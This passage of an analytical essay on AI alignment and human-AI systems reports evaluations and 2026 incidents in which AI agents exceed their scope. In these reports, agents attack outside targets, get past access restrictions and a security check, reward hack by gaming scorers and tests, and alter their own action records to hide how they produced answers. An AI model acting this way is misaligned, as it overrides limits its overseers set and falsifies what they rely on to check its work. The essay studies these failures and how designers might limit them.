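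The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to plant malicious code in open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to bring out this behaviour, Astra always considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning but still often exceeded it.

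This is closer to misalignment than to misunderstanding, because the model considered a limit and then crossed it. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real networks. The institute had not yet settled whether that was the case.

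### What the tests leave open about ordinary use

Evaluators choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and they often remove safeguards that customers would have, so these figures don't measure how often models misbehave in everyday use. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that the most common failures in deployed products were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task. It had no evidence that those models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways.

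By September 2026, earlier OpenAI models had been involved in a serious security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI traced most misalignment in coding to an excessive drive to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, rather than to a secret agenda. In 54,218 simulated tasks, no action was flagged as part of a broader misaligned plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports no new concerning alignment properties. These reports are reassuring, but they come from the developers, and good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may detect that it is being tested.

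OpenAI also tested anti-scheming training on an internal set of conversations, representative of real use, that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have fixed code when it hasn't. The training reduced deception from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a much smaller drop than in the scheming tests. OpenAI could not fully explain the difference.

A workplace test in the Astra report allows a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the instructions it is given. OpenAI placed agents in realistic email, browsing and sales applications. The requests were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

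| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

For unauthorised transactions, such as the flight charged to the wrong card in Long and Chilton's example, adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as switching to the newer one. Across all kinds of failure, switching models helped more. The two improvements are not independent, though, because OpenAI trained Astra to follow such policies. The table is also weak evidence about a model with hidden goals, because a confirmation policy works only if the agent obeys it.

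### Ratings also pass through an interface

Interface researchers can fairly reply that if developers use human judgements to align models, somebody has to design the screen on which people make those judgements. Shi (2026) argues in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers too often treat that screen as an implementation detail.

Shi's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Its annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36. Because comparisons from the same prompt are closely related, the decision to show annotators several responses at once also changed the training procedure. OpenAI had to process those comparisons together to keep the model from overfitting, or learning the quirks of the sample.

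Shi also describes two newer interfaces that Shi helped develop. One, for training simulated agents such as robots, groups similar behaviours in a circular chart so that annotators can compare whole groups instead of single pairs. The other, DxHF, breaks two chatbot answers into individual claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between claims that correspond. Shi's paper offers a framework and case studies but does not test whether a model trained through such an interface becomes less deceptive.

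Hullman is more cautious about what interface research can add here. She agrees that the details of rating tasks matter, such as how many items people see at once and how often they make careless errors. But she thinks machine learning researchers could probably work out these details themselves, and that interface researchers can contribute more by rethinking what a system is for.

The reply refutes the view that developers can align a model first and leave interfaces for later. In the clinic example, placing the log next to each report might raise the share of annotators who notice the false claim from 30 to 60 per cent, and training would then reward the honest report. Christiano and colleagues' analysis also supports this, because every labelling mistake that a better screen prevents removes one advantage of the human simulator.

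DxHF does not answer Christiano and colleagues' main counterexample, in which the labels contain no mistakes and the two reporters still score the same. It also does not help if the relevant fact is missing from both answers. It can make the sentence "I checked all the records" easier to find, but the annotator still needs other evidence to know that it is false. Shi suggests that future interfaces could use AI to summarise long outputs and point out possible problems. Christiano and colleagues considered much stronger help from assistants they assumed to be honest, and still found cases in which training could fail.

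Better ratings might make a misaligned model more capable without changing its motives. Jha and colleagues note that research that reduces false statements also makes the system more competent, so people worried about an AI takeover may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

Developers can also find the truth in ways that users can't. In one test, OpenAI disabled a model's search tool and gave it a task that would normally require searching. The evaluators knew that the search could not have worked, so they did not have to judge the answer by its appearance. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. A developer can plant known faults thousands of times before release, which a clinic manager cannot do in every task she delegates. But the developer can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, just as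 the trusted person in the SmartVault could label only attacks that people know how to carry out.

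## The case for judging the human and the AI as one system

Even if a developer plants thousands of faults to test a model before release, those tests leave out the clinic where it will work, including the old booking system, the staff and their habits. Some researchers conclude that we should judge whether the model, the product and the people together transfer the records intact, rather than judge the model or the interface alone. This idea comes from safety engineering, robotics and arguments about the misuse of AI, and "system" means something different in each.

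### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson disputes the assumption that accidents come from failing components, so that reliable components prevent them. She accepts it for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past, but not for complex ones in which software, operators and managers all affect the outcome. *System safety engineering* (2014), a post about the book on the blog Understanding Society, quotes her summary: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

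Parts that work exactly as designed can still interact unsafely, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The clinic's telephone appointments are a good example. The old system, the agent and the comparison of records each did what somebody had specified, but patients would still miss their calls, and making each part more reliable would not help them.

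Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, according to Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018). Engineers decide which constraints the whole system's behaviour must satisfy, then design the system to enforce them. For example, air traffic control, as Dulac and colleagues describe it, divides airspace into sectors that hardly interact and strictly limits how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it matters. But added safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted.

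Unlike a valve, a misaligned AI may have goals and wait until nobody is looking to act on them. But system safety also deals with people, who have goals too. Dulac and colleagues note that employees can do their jobs reliably and still compromise safety if the organisation rewards something else. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a space station milestone, while managers maintained that safety came first. That resembles the excessive drive to finish that OpenAI found in its coding agents, but it is a weaker model of an agent that deliberately works around the controls.

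### A robot that earns the human's reward

Robotics researchers made the pair of human and machine the object of a formal definition. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe alignment as a game with two players. The human knows what she wants, which a parameter $\theta$ represents, and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state of the world $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and both receive the same reward:

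$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

In the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and infers what reward she is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it for alignment. First, the robot could adopt the person's reward as its own, so that after watching people in the morning it wants coffee for itself instead of learning to make it for them. Second, watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where she keeps the spare beans, and if it asked her what the steam button does.

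Their example about office supplies shows why a human would choose to teach the robot. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. For any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, she gains overall by giving up a little reward on her own turn to send the better signal.

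Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot had to learn which areas of a grid were valuable. The robot did better after demonstrations that an algorithm designed for teaching than after ones that simply collected the most reward. The simulations involved no people, so they support the logic of the game more than any claim about real users.

The game supports the interface researchers' view that alignment can happen during use, through questions and teaching. But it leaves out much of what they study, because it assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start and that $\theta$ never changes. It doesn't describe the shopper who had no opinion about flavours until she heard the ratings, since she had no $\theta$ to teach.

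The more important assumption here is that the robot cannot have a goal of its own, because the definition of the game gives it the human's reward. The game therefore begins with a robot that is already trying to do what the human wants, as Christiano's definition requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this robot with the employees in economists' models, who have their own desires. In AI, they write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because anyone who knew the correct reward could program it in. Later work on approval training and hidden misalignment makes that hard to accept for language models, whose developers cannot directly write a goal into the weights. A later variant, the off-switch game, models when a robot that shares the human's reward would let a person turn it off.

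### What the model cannot know

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They consider a system that includes an attacker. In their example, someone asks a model for an email saying that a project deadline is close and the recipient should open the attachment. The email could be an ordinary message between colleagues or a phishing attempt, depending on the attachment, which the model isn't given. A model could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They argue that email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences.

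Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. They also accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply, agrees with parts of the essay but objects to blanket statements. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes skill.

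The phishing argument depends on the model lacking information. The clinic's fourth agent, which corrupts records to keep its access, has all the information it needs, but the manager doesn't. Scanners and other outside defences may still help her, but the essay's main reason for putting them outside the model doesn't apply to her problem.

### Two clinics with the same model

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, bring the idea to current language models. They are computer scientists at Oxford, and they write the behaviour of a product in use as

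$$B = f(M, S, C).$$

$M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffold, and $C$ is the context, which covers who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees the work.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the formula with two medical-advice products that use the same model weights. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The products behave differently, but no test of the shared model can reveal the difference. The researchers conclude that claims about a product in use need evidence from that use.

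### Sixteen benchmarks

They then examined what the field's standard tests measure. Two trained coders who were not authors read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. Three of the dimensions correspond to Terry and colleagues' specification, process and evaluation alignment. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support because none measured whether a system helps its user check an answer. Only τ-bench scored above 0 for letting the user steer the process, and it got a 1. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million logs of real conversations, scores a single response against a checklist. HELM, a large suite of tests, was the closest call. One coder gave it a 1 for its measures of explanation, but the other thought those measures served researchers and not users, and they settled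 on 0.

The audit shows that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that users can check what they get. This is less surprising given that the sample includes tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU-Pro, that were not designed to measure help for users. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks for relevance, not complete coverage, and they accept that researchers from another tradition would have used a different rubric. The audit also doesn't show that system-level measurement is absent elsewhere. OpenAI's workplace test, which ran the same models with and without a confirmation policy, is close to what Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for.

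### One prompt, three models

To test whether the scaffold makes a measurable difference, they gave three models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, 12 of which left out important information. Each model answered under four system prompts, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. One was plain. The others told the model to ask for missing details first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to add its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. Two coders rated the 180 resulting transcripts without knowing which prompt was used for each. The table gives the average score for verification support, from 0 to 2, on the 12 incomplete questions.

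| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got the maximum score on all twelve questions with the prompt that asked for help with checking, but that prompt had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored lower with it than with the plain prompt, though the differences between Llama's scores on the four prompts could be due to chance. Llama never gave users a way to steer the process, even with the prompt written to make it do so.

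Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the checking prompt with a separate GPT-4o conversation about potassium supplements and a blood-pressure drug. The model's response includes a statement of its confidence, a list of its assumptions and a suggestion to get a blood test, and they give it a score of 2. They say the example is not from the blinded test, but they don't explain why the same model did so much worse in that test.

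The test supports the paper's title, since Claude's score under the plain prompt would not have predicted its score under another. The prompt alone would not have predicted the result either, because the checking prompt raised Claude's score by 1.58 points but did not raise GPT-4o's. It therefore makes no sense to ask how well the prompt works in general.

The experiment also varied only the system prompt, although $S$ in the formula includes memory, tools and the user interface as well. A system prompt works only if the model follows it. Recorded evidence, such as a tool log, might depend much less on $M$, but the experiment did not test this.

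The study also involved no users. The coders rated whether a reply contained things like stated assumptions and their consequences, which doesn't show that anyone checked the answer and found a mistake. A reply could also contain a statement of high confidence in a wrong answer, or describe a check that would miss the error. Vishwarupe and colleagues call for a further study comparing users' confidence with how often the system is right.

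### What the formula leaves open

Both sides of the dispute can write their claims in the formula. Let $A$ be the set of behaviours that the clinic would accept. A model that is safe wherever anyone puts it satisfies

$$f(M, S, C) \in A \quad \text{for every } S \text{ and } C.$$

An interface makes up for a bad model if at least one scaffold $S$ keeps $f(M, S, C)$ inside $A$ in every context the clinic is likely to encounter. The scaffold must also leave the agent able to do its job, since otherwise disconnecting the agent from everything would meet the condition. The formula doesn't show whether such a scaffold exists for a misaligned model, which was the original question.

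The system view is still the better way to understand some failures. No single part was at fault when the telephone appointments went wrong, and a review of only the model or only the screen would probably have missed the cause. But with the agent that corrupts records, someone still has to find out what $M$ does. Testing the whole system does not remove that need, because the agent may recognise a trial, and two different models may look identical on every display.

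Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence from one level, such as tests of single responses, gives only an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as a product in use. If this bound refers to how well the system performs, their own result contradicts it, because Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the scaffold improved. A scaffold can make a system better or worse than tests of the model suggest.

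Their reporting template is more useful. It replaces "model $M$ is aligned" with $M$'s scores on named dimensions, under scaffold $S$ and in context $C$. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. A clinic could then see that a vendor had tested its agent only with experienced staff, or never with the tools the clinic plans to connect.

### When the system contains many AIs

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the system being judged to whole societies of people and machines. He argues that alignment does not compose, so aligned systems can form a group that behaves badly. Suppose hundreds of clinics use agents to book appointments with the same few specialists, and each agent provisionally reserves several slots to give its patients a choice. The specialists then have no free appointments left, even though every clinic's manager is satisfied and can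 see on her screen exactly what her agent did.

Some of the experiments Großmann cites suggest that a system should be judged as a whole. In one, researchers built single agents and multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform moved groups of agents towards the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. Großmann cautions that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

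The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to separate the individual from the group. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack as outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Both the agent's own disposition and the example of its peers contributed to the problem.

Harm can also build up without any conversation between agents. In predictive policing, a program sends officers where past records show crime, the officers record more crime there, and the program then sends still more officers. Großmann cites an analysis by Ensign and colleagues, who found that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. A better display for one officer would not reveal the loop, because the pattern appears only in citywide records.

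If good parts do not guarantee a good system, a system might also work well despite some bad parts. The distance kept between aircraft lets air traffic control tolerate a controller's mistakes, and a strong interface would have to provide a similar margin of safety for a misaligned model. Großmann does not make this argument, but regards model alignment as one important form of risk control, alongside monitoring after release and institutions that can respond quickly when something goes wrong.

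### Who answers for the result

System-level claims make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the clinic's records are wrong, the model's developer can blame the prompt, the company that sells the product can blame the model, and both can blame the manager for not looking at the log. The scaffold test shows that such disputes may have no clear answer. If GPT-4o gives users no help with checking, the prompt's author can fairly say that the same prompt worked with Claude, but that does not show whether the developer or the company that paired the prompt with GPT-4o is responsible.

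Narayanan and Kapoor admit this. They suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it would simplify liability, with developers paying only when a model breaks its safety guarantees. Without that assumption, they write, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy". Großmann insists that people and institutions should remain responsible for actions they hand to an AI, and that whoever deploys an agent or gives it resources should remain identifiable and accountable. The AlienChat case shows that courts can sometimes assign this responsibility.

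Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the least cost avoider principle, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the invented telephone numbers, that is probably the company selling the product. It could make one change for all its customers so that the closing message includes rejections like the twenty in the tool log, which each clinic would otherwise have to look for itself. The answer is less certain for an agent that corrupts records on purpose. The model's developer is best placed to inspect and retrain it, but nobody yet knows what reliable prevention would cost.

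## Whether a clear statement of the goal binds the AI

When a clinic finds twenty wrong records, the agent may have misunderstood the manager, or it may have understood her and done something else, which can be called disregard. The records look the same either way, but the two failures need different fixes.

Clarifying questions and confirmed plans prevent misunderstanding by supplying a missing fact, such as how to treat the calls to patients abroad. They don't prevent disregard, because the AI already has the facts it needs. The agent that made up telephone numbers could first have shown the manager a plan to leave out any rejected records and put them on a list. She would have approved the plan, but the agent could still have made up the numbers, because her approval doesn't constrain it unless software outside the model enforces the plan.

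Long and Chilton distinguish acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. A confirmed plan is evidence that the AI understood the request, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will comply.

Ignorance used to be a good explanation for reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, mentions an AI that played the video game CoastRunners. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was defeating the game's purpose. Modern language models can describe their designers' intentions in some detail and claim that they would never reward hack, but some do it anyway.

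### A test for telling them apart

Anyone who can run an agent many times can look for the difference in three steps:

1. Give the agent the task as a user would normally word it, and count the violations.
2. State the disputed rule explicitly, and count again.
3. Ask the model separately what the user wanted, or whether the action fits her intention.

In the clinic, the manager might tell the model never to enter a telephone number that is missing from the old records. If it then stops making up numbers, her original wording was probably at fault. If it continues and wrongly describes what she wanted, it still misunderstands. If it continues but describes what she wanted correctly, it is more likely disregarding the rule than misunderstanding it.

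The manager can't do this because she moves her records only once. The company selling the agent can, but it needs many runs. An agent that kept the rule in all 20 runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The third step can also mislead, because a model may state a rule correctly when asked but lose track of it during a long job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. In this test, forgetting a rule would look the same as disregarding it, though a timely reminder might fix the forgetting.

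### How rarely models ask

Misunderstanding remains common, partly because models seldom ask questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and chatbots establish that they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. They compared logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

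Users asked the chatbots to clarify something in 6 per cent of their turns, while the chatbots asked users to clarify in only 2 per cent. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. The chatbots also often said they understood, which Shaikh and colleagues think gives a false sense of understanding.

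Early misunderstandings tended to lead to more. In the ChatGPT logs, users had to correct or restate something at the first opportunity 12 per cent of the time. After one such turn, they had to do so again in the next turn 30 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues describe a similar "clarification spiral" among programmers, in which the agent starts coding on a wrong assumption, the programmer rejects the result and adds a requirement, and a new misunderstanding appears.

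Shaikh and colleagues built Rifts to test whether models ask questions when they should. The benchmark contains 1,740 opening requests from real ChatGPT conversations. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", are hard to answer without more information, while others, such as a routine code conversion, can be answered without asking anything. Depending on the request, the correct reply asks for clarification, asks a follow-up question or does neither. Choosing among these at random would score 33 per cent.

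The standard models averaged 23 per cent. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed, but only 2 per cent of the time when one was.

Shaikh and colleagues then tried a remedy that does not change the assistant's weights. They trained a second, small model to predict from the request how the user would have to continue. When it predicted trouble, the system added an instruction for the assistant to ask the user a question. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54 per cent on the benchmark. It would probably do less well on ordinary requests, because versions of the same predictor had also selected the benchmark's tasks, and the predictor was only modestly better than chance over a wider range of conversations. The benchmark also measures only whether the model asks, not whether the user gets a better result.

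The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may not score as low. But the results for the remedy are consistent with Peng and colleagues' results for Morae, and both studies show that a scaffold can make a cooperative model ask questions.

### Violations that the model can recognise

METR's 2025 study comes closest to the full test for disregard. METR gave OpenAI's o3 and other models tasks in software development and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The program it submitted found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and also interfered with the timing.

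METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its reward hacking to be what the user intended. This makes the "no" more informative, because o3 didn't give that answer whenever it was asked. But METR asked after o3 had produced the plan, so the answer doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's intention beforehand.

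METR also tested more explicit instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR cautions that this scenario was contrived and that o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

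This fits the narrow meaning of misalignment, since o3 acted against an intention it could identify. It doesn't require a secret long-term goal. METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, and that METR's test tasks probably resembled the ones developers train models to score well on.

Reward hacking also depended heavily on the situation. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in a set of AI research tasks, where o3 could see the whole scoring function. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

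### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured disregard for instructions without having to judge each case. They took existing programming tasks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so an agent whose program passes must have violated them.

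Some of the tasks were short programming problems, and others were repairs to real software with many files. GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of the software repairs when one expected result was wrong, and in 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with one wrong expected result.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the instructions and the scaffold, which shows how much of the cheating a designer could prevent. The results below are for tasks whose tests contradicted each other. The last column is the second cheating rate divided by the first.

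| Model and task | Change | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter wording | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | Option to stop and call a human | 54% | 9% | 17% |
| o3, software repairs | Option to stop and call a human | 49% | 12% | 24% |

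On the short problems, the loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the demand to pass the tests was removed, so that faulty specification alone does not seem to explain the cheating. The strictest instructions were to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the problem, and not bend the code to fit. They almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated in 33 per cent of cases.

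For the software repairs, strict wording in the prompt helped much less than letting the agent submit a set phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a human. One likely reason is that the scaffold conflicted with the prompt. The prompt told the agent to stop at a faulty test, but the scaffold reported each failed attempt back and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns.

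Much of GPT-5's cheating therefore seems to have come from having no acceptable way to fail. A designer can add one, such as a "number missing, refer to staff" button in the clinic's booking system, so that the agent can finish without inventing anything. But such an option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and even GPT-5 cheated on about one in eleven impossible tasks when it had both this option and an explicit rule.

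### A score that depends on the user's intention

By June 2026, models were cheating often enough to disrupt measurements of what they can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out.

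METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

All three calculations cover the same model behaviour, but they differ in whether a result counts when the model got it in a way the evaluator had ruled out. Customers face a similar problem, because a model that "completes" a long job may have done so in a way they would have rejected.

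METR was somewhat reassured by how overt the misbehaviour was. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR would therefore worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

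### Incidents in 2026

Several incidents outside ordinary testing raised the same question. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the challenge's instructions, and spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

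In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security check blocked the attempt, and the model found a way around it. It told the user it was doing this, and its reasoning matched what it said. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these, then restored access for a limited group with new training, monitoring and user controls.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the investigations by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on hacking exercises, some of which may have been impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents'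 role only about a week later.

The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the exercises. According to METR and Redwood, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. They also altered records of their own actions. As in ImpossibleBench, difficulty seems to have mattered. Of the exercises the agents discussed, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent.

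Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

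### Were the instructions to blame?

Defenders of the interface view can reply that people set up many of these situations badly. The model that posted to GitHub had two conflicting instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on exercises that called for hacking, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check what limits OpenAI stated in it. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

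Conflicting instructions can explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but they explain less well why it spent an hour getting past a block. The model might conceivably have mistaken the block for a technical fault. That explanation doesn't fit the second OpenAI case, where the model told the user that it was circumventing a security check.

The Hugging Face agents also seem to have understood what the evaluators wanted. They expected the scorer to reject their answers if it could tell how they had got them, so they altered their records to hide it. The agent that Großmann quotes even knew that the attack was out of scope. A better prompt might still have prevented the attack, because an agent can understand a limit without giving it enough weight. Without the original prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how likely that is.

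METR paid the people who tested its tasks more for higher scores, so they had a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This suggests that the instructions were clear enough for people who wanted to follow them. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

If a specification is complete only when it rules out every unwanted route, then any time an AI disregards the user's goal, the specification counts as having failed. Few users could write a specification that complete, and writing it might take longer than the task. A manager who asks an agent to move her records should not have to tell it not to invent telephone numbers. Terry and colleagues use a more practical standard for specification alignment, reasonable certainty that the system has understood, but some of these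 models met it and still did something else.

A clear statement of the goal is therefore better seen as a way to reduce violations than as a binding constraint on the AI. How much it reduces them depends on the model, the task and whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop. Conflicting instructions and the lack of an acceptable way to stop are easy to fix, so designers should fix them first. The violations that remain after that come from the model itself.

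Agreeing on a rule in advance also helps when the agent breaks it. If the manager and the agent have agreed that rejected records go on a list, a made-up telephone number clearly breaks the rule. The manager doesn't have to wonder whether she explained the task badly, although she still has to find the made-up number among 10,000 records.

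## Whether users can trust what an AI shows of its process

A made-up telephone number is hard to find among 10,000 records, so the clinic's manager might look at how the agent worked instead. Her screen could draw on the agent's own account, recorded evidence or a reading of the model's internals.

The agent's own account is what the model writes about its work, such as a plan, a closing summary or the reasoning text it produces before acting. It can misdescribe what the agent did or why. Recorded evidence, such as a tool log or a series of screenshots, can be wrong if the recording software is faulty or the agent alters the records, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A reading of the model's internals comes from a tool that translates activity inside the network into terms people understand, and that translation can be wrong.

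The agent's account, the log, and a reading of the model's internals can also be accurate but incomplete. The account may leave out the invented numbers. The log contains them but doesn't mark them as invented. A reading of the internals may cover thousands of patterns and miss the one that was active when the agent made the numbers up.

### Does the reasoning text reflect the reasoning?

A model's chain of thought may have little to do with how the network arrived at its answer, even though it looks like a transcript of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the mechanisms the model used. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

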